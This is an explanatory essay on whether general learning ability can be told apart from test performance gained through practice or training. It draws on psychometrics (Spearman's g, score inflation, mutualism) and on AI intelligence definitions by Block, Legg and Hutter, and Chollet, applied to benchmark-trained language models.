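# Whether general learning ability can be told apart from test performance gained by intensive training

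## What general ability, specific skill and a test score are

A mental test is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People use the scores to judge abilities that reach well beyond those tasks. Suppose two people get the same score on a reasoning test, higher than about 98 per cent of the population, but one had never seen a test of that kind and the other had practised that type of question for months. Most people would expect the first to cope better with the next unfamiliar problem. They would be distinguishing general learning ability, which is the capacity to acquire new skills across many kinds of task, from specific skill, which is competence at one kind of task that does not carry over to others. It can also be unclear which of the two an AI system's score reflects, because developers can train these systems on enormous amounts of test-like material.

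As early as 1915, *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency* described two people who begin equally fast and accurate at adding columns of figures and are equal again after the same number of repetitions. One had the best instruction available and the other worked alone. The article judged the self-taught person more competent because the other had borrowed the results of a teacher's knowledge. Making that judgment requires knowing how each person learned, since their final scores are the same.

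### A test is a sample

Almost every test contains a small sample of the tasks its users care about. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) gives the example of a magazine publisher who wants interns with strong vocabularies. A typical adolescent knows far too many words to test them all, so the publisher picks 40 that some applicants will know and others will not. These words are useful only because applicants who know more of them tend to know more of the thousands of words left off the test. Suppose someone teaches every applicant the 40 words just before the test. Most will then get high scores whatever their vocabulary, and those who listened to the lesson will outscore those who know more words. The test is still a good one and the applicants do know the 40 words, but the publisher can no longer use their scores to infer how many other words they know.

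Koretz calls this score inflation, meaning a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency in the wider domain. Coaching, the deliberate teaching of a test's content or strategies, does not always cause it. A child who has never seen a machine-read answer sheet may score below her real level, and spending a few minutes explaining the bubbles to her makes her score more accurate. Some tests also cover everything the user wants to measure, rather than a sample of it. A teacher who wants to know whether the class has learned this week's word list is interested in exactly those words, so pupils are meant to drill them. Whether practice spoils a score therefore depends on what the user of the score hopes to predict.

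### The general factor

Performance on one task can predict performance on another only if people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, found that they do, after several earlier researchers had found almost no relation. He took preparatory school pupils' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their rank in music, and their results on a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and computed the correlation for every pair. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation. All the correlations were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination. The pattern has held up, and Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation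 between different mental abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Spearman proposed that every intellectual activity draws on one common function plus a specific factor particular to that activity. The general factor, or g, is now the name for the statistical factor that captures what scores on many different mental tests have in common. A test's g loading is its correlation with g. Spearman's estimates, corrected for measurement error, ranged from 0.99 for classics to 0.44 for telling weights apart, with music at 0.70. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with g, which was about half for music and about a fifth for weights. In modern test batteries, g typically accounts for 35 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, according to Gignac and Szodorai.

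In its simplest form the model is:

score = loading × g + specific part + error

All quantities here are in standard deviations, so 0 is the average and a score of 2 is higher than about 98 per cent of people's scores. The specific part of a score is whatever helps on this test but not on others, such as a knack for the format or knowledge of particular items. Error is luck, such as a bad night's sleep or a good guess. The general factor, g, describes how scores vary together, so researchers can find it only by comparing many people. They disagree about whether it reflects a single cause in the mind, and whether it measures general learning ability is an open question.

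Spearman wanted to correlate natural abilities, and warned that mixing people who had practised a test with people new to it might make the results worthless. The practice effects he collected from earlier work varied widely. Trained acousticians could distinguish tones about a third of a vibration per second apart, while educated people without musical training needed a gap of about four, even after a quarter of an hour's warm-up. Long practice barely improved the discrimination of weights. Two experimenters could detect a difference of one part in 21 when they began their research and one part in 23 when they finished. Pitch discrimination, the more trainable of the two, still had a g loading of 0.94, so a high g loading evidently does not make a test resistant to practice. Spearman found no data on how training affects intelligence itself, and could only try to compare pupils with similar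 schooling.

### The same score with different predictions

Test A has a g loading of 0.8 and test B has a loading of 0.7. If g is the only thing they share, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Suppose someone who has never practised scores 2 standard deviations above the mean on A. The best estimate of their g is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is below 2 because the specific part and luck usually contribute to a very high score. Their predicted score on B is 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12.

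A different person scores 0.5 on A before any coaching, which gives an estimated g of 0.4 and a prediction of 0.28 for B. Months of coaching then raise the score on A to 2. If the coaching affected only A's specific part, g has not changed and the prediction for B is still 0.28. g accounts for 0.32 points of the coached score, compared with 1.28 points for the person who scored 2 without coaching.

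But the months of work might have raised g itself. For A to rise from 0.5 to 2 with the specific part unchanged, g would have to rise by 1.5 ÷ 0.8, or 1.875. The score on B should then rise too, by 0.7 × 1.875, to about 1.59.

| History | Score on A | Estimated g | Predicted score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never practised | 2 | 1.6 | 1.12 |
| Rose from 0.5, gain confined to A | 2 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Rose from 0.5, gain entirely in g | 2 | 2.28 | 1.59 |

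Test A cannot separate these cases. Test B helps, but not much for a single person, because individual scores on B scatter around their predicted value with a standard deviation of about 0.83, as large as the gap between the first two rows. Someone who scored 0.7 on B could easily belong to either row. Averages over large groups would separate the cases far better, as would a long series of further tests for one person.

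Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who wanted an intelligence test free of cultural knowledge, divided the score more finely. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reproduces the equation that Cattell and colleagues published in 1941:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

P is performance on the test. G is inborn general ability, and dG is the further general ability that a person's environment has developed. The term c is the fit between the person's culture and the test's, and t is familiarity with tests, including test training. The remaining terms are temporary changes in ability (f) and in effort (fv), chance error (e) and special abilities (K). Months of drill could raise t, which helps only with tests, or dG, which should also help with many other things. A tester who has only P cannot tell which one rose.

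### Fluid and crystallised ability

Cattell is better known for the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability, which he published in 1943. Fluid ability is a general power to perceive relations, whether new or familiar. Crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement that a person first built up in a particular field by using fluid ability and can now apply without fresh insight. Current usage is similar. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* defines fluid intelligence as deliberate reasoning about novel problems that earlier knowledge cannot solve, and crystallised intelligence as the understanding and use of culturally valued knowledge. Fluid intelligence grows until young adulthood, levels off and then declines, while crystallised intelligence can keep growing well into adult life.

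Cattell took much of the idea from Donald Hebb, who tested people after brain surgery. Brown describes one of Hebb's patients, who had lost his right temporal lobe at 22. At 30 he scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal tests. Hebb came to think that a person may need intellectual power to produce a superior response for the first time, but not necessarily to keep producing it.

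Fluid ability should not be equated with general ability, or crystallised ability with the results of drill, because some learned knowledge applies much more widely than other learned knowledge. A large vocabulary helps in many situations, while familiarity with one puzzle format may help with nothing else. The important difference between the two test-takers described at the start is how widely each can apply what they have learned.

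### Near and far transfer

In psychology, transfer means that training on one task improves performance on others. Near transfer is to similar tasks and far transfer is to dissimilar ones. For example, practising number series might improve someone's performance on letter series, which would be near transfer. If it also improved their grasp of a legal argument, that would be far transfer.

Near transfer is weak evidence of a gain in g, because similar tests share more than g. Spearman found this when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The ability common to the Latin pair overlapped with the ability common to the French pair by 74 per cent, and the other 26 per cent was specific to each pair. Many modern models therefore place a layer of broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning or short-term memory, between g and the individual tests. Training might improve only these broad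 abilities. A gain in g should also raise scores on very different tests, most of all on those with high g loadings.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of debate about far transfer remained unresolved because researchers had not specified how different a new task must be from the old one to count as far transfer. They set out nine dimensions relevant to transfer and thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for all of them. A claim that training "does not transfer" means little unless we know how much the new task differed from the old one.

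### Intelligence as the ability to learn

The first intelligence testers tried to keep training out of the score. Alfred Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, presented a series of short tests for identifying backward schoolchildren. He wanted to measure natural intelligence apart from instruction, so the examiner was to treat each child as unable to read or write, and he allowed no test that a child might pass by rote learning.

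In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of leading investigators, fourteen by EBSCO's count, on what intelligence is and how to measure it. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, identify the abilities to learn and to adapt to the environment as the themes the contributors stressed. Stephen Colvin made the most direct statement, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, when he equated intelligence with the capacity to learn. He also recognized that testers of the day did not observe anyone learning. They used vocabulary and arithmetic questions to find out what a person had already learned, and inferred from this how well the person learns. Colvin wrote that the inference is sound only if everyone tested has had "a common opportunity to learn" the material. Months of private drill on the test clearly violate that condition.

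Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, was more cautious about what a score means. He valued a score for predicting how well a person will do in other intellectual tasks, and he thought testers should claim no more predictive power than they had demonstrated. He expected a twelve-year-old's score to predict success at book-learning rather well, thinking about machines, crops or merchandise less well, and thinking about people perhaps worse still. He called the effect of coaching a "fundamental" problem for the use of tests in schools and industry.

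Edwin Boring (1923), in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test. This definition removes the problem of telling ability from test performance, because two people with equal scores are equally intelligent, however they got those scores. Sternberg and Kaufman call it empty and circular, and Lewis Terman had warned in the 1921 symposium against defining intelligence solely by success on a given scale. The definition also would not help the publisher in Koretz's example, who needs interns who know the words that were not on the test.

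### Benchmarks and language models

AI researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, consists of programming problems, and in HellaSwag the system must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. These tasks too are samples, and a developer who reports a high score on HumanEval wants customers to conclude that the system can write other programs.

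Most systems that take these tests today are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, changing the numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. They then train it on example answers and on problems where its solutions are scored, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The training data at either stage can include the benchmark itself or material that resembles it.

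Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence, in people and machines alike, as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. Ideally, then, a test-taker should not know in advance what type of question will appear. They call success after instruction or practice in one domain "achievement", and exceptional performance after extensive practice "expertise". Because developers often train AI systems on the content of the tests, Gignac and Szodorai judged in early 2024 that the systems of the time had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence.

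The distinction is useful, but their standard is hard to apply. Every adult who takes a reasoning test has seen similar problems before, so novelty is a matter of degree even for people. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it is unclear what its unpractised score would be. The loadings in the worked example also come from differences between people, so they may not hold for machines.

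### Two separate questions

One question is whether general learning ability differs from trained performance or is only a name for a large stock of skills. A separate question is whether test scores could reveal the difference if it exists, since failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. Koretz's applicants differ in vocabulary, but after they are taught the 40 words on the test, their scores on those words no longer show it. Their scores on 40 new words from the dictionary would. It is less obvious how to make such a new test for general learning ability, because nobody has a complete list of tasks to draw from.

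## Definitions and thought experiments that separate intelligence from skill

A system with enough skills could behave the same way as one that can learn. If the two behaved alike in every possible situation, it is unclear how they would differ. Philosophers and computer scientists have addressed this problem by imagining such cases and by writing definitions under which two systems with the same skill can differ in intelligence.

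### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

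Block's machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge types, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not relative cleverness. He accepted that machines could have intelligence of their own if their designers gave them general mechanisms for learning and solving problems.

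Another of his examples is closer to test practice. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, so his excellent moves are no evidence of how well he plays chess.

Block argued that the conversation machine only has to be conceivable, even if nobody could build it, because a claim about the concept of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case. He calculated that if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the machine's list needs 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He added that the list could be shrunk by using a smaller vocabulary, storing the conversations as a branching tree instead of separately, and allowing the machine a human level of inattention, though he admitted that such savings only postpone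 the combinatorial explosion.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert explosive searches of this kind. A defender of the Turing test could therefore require a system to respond sensibly without such a search. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the requirement concerns what happens inside the system. He also doubted that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in someone's body could reproduce that person's replies without an explosive search, and he thought it would not be intelligent.

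Block's answer counts against defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, but much less against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. No real system can store 10^1500 conversations, so one that copes with whatever a judge types for an hour must be working out most of its replies. But any computer can store the answers to a benchmark of a thousand fixed questions. The strength of behavioural evidence therefore depends on how many situations the tester could present, compared with how many answers the system could have stored. Even a system that works out its replies may have needed an enormous amount of training to do so, which Block's argument does not address.

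### Success at new goals

Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence requires success at novel goals. Block's machine could not show any intelligence by this definition, because no conversation is new to it.

They count bar and medical licensing examinations as tests of achievement, since candidates study the content beforehand. Their example of expertise is a college student who practised recalling digits for about 600 hours and could then repeat 106 of them, while a typical adult manages about seven. Such gains can be extremely narrow. In another experiment they cite, training people to remember digits did not improve their memory for letters.

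Their conclusion that AI had shown little evidence of intelligence applies to the systems of early 2024. A system that solved a problem nobody had solved before would come much closer to meeting their definition, because its training data could not have contained the solution.

However, the definition does not distinguish between a system that needs a little preparation to succeed at a new goal and one that needs a vast amount.

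### Reward across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to express breadth in a formula. Their agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, receives observations and rewards from an environment and chooses actions. In one example, the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

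Their measure of an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and V is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, where the total cannot exceed 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

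This measure gives narrow skill a low score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a lot of reward at chess and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very basic learner that records which action has earned the most after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

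The formula nevertheless does not account for training before the agent entered the environment. It represents the agent as a rule that maps everything observed so far to a next action, so two agents with the same rule get the same score, however they acquired it. Learning speed within the environment does affect the score, because a slow learner misses rewards. But an agent already trained on thousands of simple environments would collect rewards in them from the first step, and would outscore an equally quick learner that was new to them.

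Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. They argued that a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Similarly, they replied to Block that if a system succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Yet they also wrote that the ability to deal with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. Their formula cannot make that distinction because it has no term for earlier experience. Gignac and Szodorai object on similar grounds that the definition does not require the goals to be novel.

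This gap hardly matters in the full, infinite sum, since nobody could train an agent on every environment. But any real test must use a finite sample, and a developer who knew roughly what was in the sample could train for it.

### Skill in relation to priors and experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that a definition of intelligence must account for built-in knowledge and training data, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by supplying unlimited amounts of either. For example, a program could store game situations with the right action for each, and treat any new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would never get better at generalising. High skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person, who had to learn the game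 from scratch, but not in a program that reached its skill in another way.

He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. In his model a learning system trains on a task and writes a "skill program" for it. The skill program is then frozen and has to deal with test situations. Skill is a property of the skill program, while intelligence is a property of the system that wrote it. The formula, for the case where a system has to reach a set level of skill, is:

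I = average over tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × sum over curricula C of (p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E))]

The scope is the set of tasks that the evaluator values and that the system can learn to the required skill level, θ. The value the evaluator places on reaching that level is ω.

The other terms compare lengths of computer programs. S is the length of the shortest program that solves the task at the required level. P, for priors, is the share of S that the system's initial state already supplies. If S is 1,000 bits and someone with access to the untrained system could write the solution in 900 more bits, P is 0.1. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to P.

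E, for experience, is the sum of the relevant and new information that the system receives at each step of training, again as a share of S. Information is new if this system doesn't already have it at that step. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps of a hundred, the other ninety add nothing to its E, while a slow learner that needs all hundred accumulates experience throughout.

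Generalisation difficulty (GD) starts from the system's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations. It is the share of S that must still be added to these to solve the test situations. Chollet illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the rule "positive numbers are true" fits both. The rule fails on a new point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. If the shortest training solution can handle everything in the test, GD is zero, and the task adds nothing to the intelligence score.

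The curriculum, C, is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score. Better teaching can also raise the score.

### Four systems with the same skill

Suppose the scope is a single task, ω and θ are both 1, and the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The fast learner and the slow learner start with the same 100 bits of relevant knowledge and use the same lessons. The fast learner absorbs the remaining 900 bits on the first pass. The slow learner absorbs only a little on each pass, so the same material keeps counting as new, and it accumulates 3,900 bits of experience before it can solve the task. The table also includes a system whose developers built in most of the solution and one that started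 with the whole solution.

| System | Final skill | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Most of the solution built in | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Whole solution built in | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner scores four times as high as the slow learner, though a test of final skill would show no difference. Block's machine belongs in the bottom row, so Chollet's formula is consistent with Block's intuition. This is possible because the formula depends on what the system contained before the test.

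In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), the OpenAI co-founder compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought AI models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations on them.

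This is an analogy, and he offered no measurements. It also assumes that the drilled student needed all that practice. Someone might reach a high level in 100 hours and keep practicing for another 9,900 because they enjoy it or want to win. Chollet's experience term, E, would not count repetition that taught the student nothing new. Hours of practice are therefore a poor measure of E unless we also know how the student's skill grew over those hours.

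### Nobody can compute the terms

The numbers in the table are invented, and no method exists for finding the real ones. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich discusses Chollet's proposal with an imagined former student, Quisani. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the mathematics unconvincing. The length of the shortest program for a given output is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can find it in every case. Gurevich shows that no algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within a fixed margin of error. A search may keep finding shorter programs, but there is no general way to tell how close they are to the shortest.

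The length also depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because a change of language alters lengths by at most a constant. Gurevich points out that the constant can be as large as you like, which makes a ratio of lengths useless as a measure. Suppose generalisation difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every length is a million bits greater, it becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

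The same change, adding a million bits to every length, affects the four systems above unevenly. Their scores become roughly 1,001, 250, 1,000 and 1,000. The fast learner still scores four times as high as the slow one because they differ only in experience, which is a difference between lengths, so the added million cancels out. But the systems with built-in solutions now score about the same as the fast learner. The penalty for building in the answer therefore depends on choosing a suitable language.

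Quisani suggests fixing one language that has as little as possible built into it. Gurevich accepts this in principle, though the lengths would still be uncomputable. Legg and Hutter face the same problem with K, and they respond by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but in practice they check for a long list of particular patterns. An intelligence test could likewise approximate the definition. The C-Test, an early example, replaced K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time, and its designers gave it to people with plausible results.

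That defence is reasonable for the general idea, but it does not justify assigning numbers to particular systems. Gurevich thought Chollet's formalism could still serve as motivation and inspiration. An evaluator guided by it would find out what a system knew at the start, how much relevant material it saw and how far the test differed from that material. Rough answers can be useful even when nobody can calculate the ratio.

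Another objection is that Chollet measures something real but wrongly calls it intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai regard learning as only one part of human intelligence. Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes another measure, answers the general charge of redefining intelligence by pointing out that the charge assumes a "real" intelligence, on which there is no consensus. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. These points settle the dispute over the word but do not answer Valiant's question. One better way to answer it would be to show that systems that learned past tasks efficiently also learn the next ones efficiently.

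### The choice of tasks

One system may learn spatial puzzles quickly and long multiplication slowly, while another does the reverse. The value the evaluator gives to each kind of task determines which system has the higher average score. Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective.

Chollet also argues that it is unavoidable, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than one of the simplest possible methods, going to the farthest remaining point each time. People handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet compares this with physical fitness, which is still a meaningful concept even though a fit person, who can run, swim and climb better than most, would not survive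 on Venus.

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the choice by including every computable environment, but they still had to choose how to weight the environments, and that choice is harder to see. Their weights favour simple environments, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The weights also depend on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing it can alter which of two agents scores higher.

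Chollet proposes using tasks that matter to people and stating the range of tasks covered. "General" is then a relative term, but still a meaningful one. Someone who learns quickly across most of what people do has an ability that a puzzle specialist lacks, even if neither could handle four-dimensional tasks.

### What evolution supplied

People seem to learn from far less experience than AI systems do, but they start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If that trial and error counted as experience, humans might be very inefficient learners. Chollet counts only its result, as priors. His formula does, however, count a neural network's repeated passes over its training data as experience if the evaluator starts counting from an untrained network.

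Chollet argues that inherited knowledge is limited because evolution can encode information in genes only slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He follows a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with some basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, most of which they share with other animals. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes, as he tried to do with his ARC puzzles.

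In the conversation with Patel, Sutskever compared driving with mathematics and programming. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may have given them most of the vision they need. It cannot have prepared anyone specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn these reliably too, he concluded that they probably have a better way of learning rather than a large stock of inherited knowledge. The argument makes inborn programming knowledge very unlikely, but evolution could still have produced the better way of learning, just as it produced good eyesight.

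### When training produces the ability to learn

If evolution can produce a way of learning, training might too. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it learns further ones faster. If the slow learner from the table trained on hundreds of other tasks and could then master a new one in a single pass, it would match the fast learner's score of 0.60 on that task. Its ability to learn would be a product of training and also general, at least across tasks of this kind.

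Chollet's definition separates prior knowledge about the world from meta-learning priors, which govern how a system turns experience into knowledge. He argues that an evaluator should control for the knowledge but not for the meta-learning priors, because those "are intelligence". A better method of learning adds little to P, the term for priors in his formula, because it contains little information about the solution to any particular task.

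He admits that the boundary is partly subjective, because knowledge also helps people learn. The brain's navigation system could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised method of learning about places. A language model's training raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Reading millions of explanations might teach a model many facts, a better way of using new explanations, or both. The evaluator must decide which part counts as a head start.

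The score also depends on when the evaluator starts counting training. Someone choosing a system to learn a new job cares how quickly it will learn from now on, so they would treat all earlier training as part of its initial state. Someone comparing two training methods would want to count the earlier training too. The meta-trained system could therefore score well for the first purpose and poorly for the second, and both scores would be valid.

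Patel raised a version of this when he asked what the more promising programming student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that the student had "it", and recalled a fellow undergraduate who did. This doesn't explain where "it" came from. The student may have been born with an unusual ability to learn, or may have spent years taking machines apart and solving puzzles for fun. In the second case, the ability came from practice that made other things easier to learn. Cattell's equation allowed for the same possibility when it separated general ability developed by a person's environment from familiarity with tests. Definitions can't settle whether drilling someone on one kind of test ever develops general ability, because that is a factual question.

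## What correlations show: between tests, and between scores and learning

Most of the evidence about general ability in people consists of correlations. Psychologists have given large batteries of tests to many thousands of people and compared each person's results across the tests, which helps to explain what g is. Less often, they have also measured how quickly people learn something new. Comparing that with test scores shows more directly whether people with high scores are good learners.

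### One common cause

Spearman thought that tests correlate because a single cause, a kind of mental energy, affects all of them. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of this view, also treated g as a real source of differences between people. Researchers have proposed many possible causes, including the speed of information processing, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time), brain size and the adaptability of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that none of these has been generally accepted.

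On this account, g affects test scores but not the reverse, so drilling someone on a test raises their score without raising g. Training that did raise g, the common cause, would also raise scores on other tests.

### Many small processes

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate without any common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If two tests each use 100 equally important bonds and share 50 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5.

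Practice on a test would strengthen some of the bonds it uses. If other tests use any of those bonds, scores on them would rise too, even though there is no general ability to improve. Someone's overall level would just reflect the number and strength of their bonds.

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should need few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage can impair one ability and leave the others intact, which is surprising if most abilities share their parts. Thomson also never identified the bonds with any known mental process. However, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) note in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*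 that later simulations showed sampling can explain the positive correlations as well as a common cause can.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism. They compared the mind to a lake. A lake with clear water may also have more fish and more kinds of plant, but this need not come from one underlying "lake quality", because the parts of the ecosystem may support each other. Similarly, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn help the child use memory more efficiently.

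Their model adapts an equation from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ × (sum over the other abilities j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ) × xᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability i grows. Its current level is xᵢ, and aᵢ determines how fast it develops. Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, which depends on things such as the capacity of the brain systems it uses. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that ability i gets from ability j. Without this help, the ability would grow quickly at first and level off at Kᵢ. With it, growth stops when:

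xᵢ = Kᵢ + sum over the other abilities j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The main simulation has 16 abilities, an average K of 3, and every M set to 0.05. Each of an average person's abilities settles at 12, because the other 15 add 15 × 0.05 × 12, or 9, to the K of 3.

The simulation covered 1,000 people. Each person's K values were independent, so someone with a high K for memory was no more likely to have a high K for language. The finished abilities still correlated at about 0.5, and a statistical analysis found a single strong general factor. A second simulation represented the common-cause view, with correlated K values and no mutual help. It gave almost the same correlations. Some versions of the two models are mathematically equivalent, and in those versions test correlations cannot distinguish them.

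In the mutualism simulation, two people can have the same high average for different reasons. One may have an exceptional K for memory and the other for language, and each strength then raises the person's other abilities.

In the model, if training raises K by 1 for a single ability, that ability settles about 1.14 higher and each of the others about 0.19 higher, a sixth as much. But if training raises only the ability's current level and not K, all the gains eventually disappear, because the final levels do not depend on the starting levels.

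Mutualism is hard to test against its rivals. In one classic study, scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18, but the correlation grew during childhood. Mutualism can explain this, but van der Maas and colleagues found the same growth in their common-cause simulation. They suggested that the best evidence against mutualism would be a measurable quantity that correlated perfectly with g. A strong general factor in infancy would also count against it.

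### Overlapping processes with a bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived the idea of sampling in 2016 with process overlap theory. They replaced Thomson's unspecified bonds with processes that psychologists study in experiments. Some handle one type of content, such as words or shapes. Others belong to executive attention, which includes keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious but wrong response. Many different tests require executive attention, but no single process is necessary for every item on every test.

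According to Conway and colleagues, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within the same domain. The chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of meeting its demands in each domain. If someone has a 0.9 chance of meeting a puzzle's spatial demands and a 0.5 chance of meeting its executive demands, their chance of solving it is 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 0.5, while raising the executive chance to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81. Intensive training in one type of content could therefore make little difference to problems that people fail mainly because of limits on attention.

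The theory is more specific than Thomson's but still incomplete. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 version did not explain how the executive system works, and that researchers disagree about which attention processes exist. The theory is also harder to check because common laboratory tests of attention measure differences between people unreliably.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of several specific abilities rather than a measurement of one general ability. Similarly, a price index can rise because everything costs more or because fuel alone has become much more expensive, and no "general price" causes the individual prices.

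### What a gain in g would mean

In each row below, tests A and B correlate at about 0.5 before training. Training then raises scores on A by 1 standard deviation.

| Explanation of the correlation | What training changes | Rise in B |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Only A's specific part | 0 |
| Common cause, equal loadings | g | 1 |
| Sampling, half the bonds shared | All of A's bonds equally | 0.5 |
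| Mutualism, 16 abilities | A's own limit, K | 0.17 |

Process overlap theory gives no single figure, because the result depends on which process improves and whether that process was the bottleneck.

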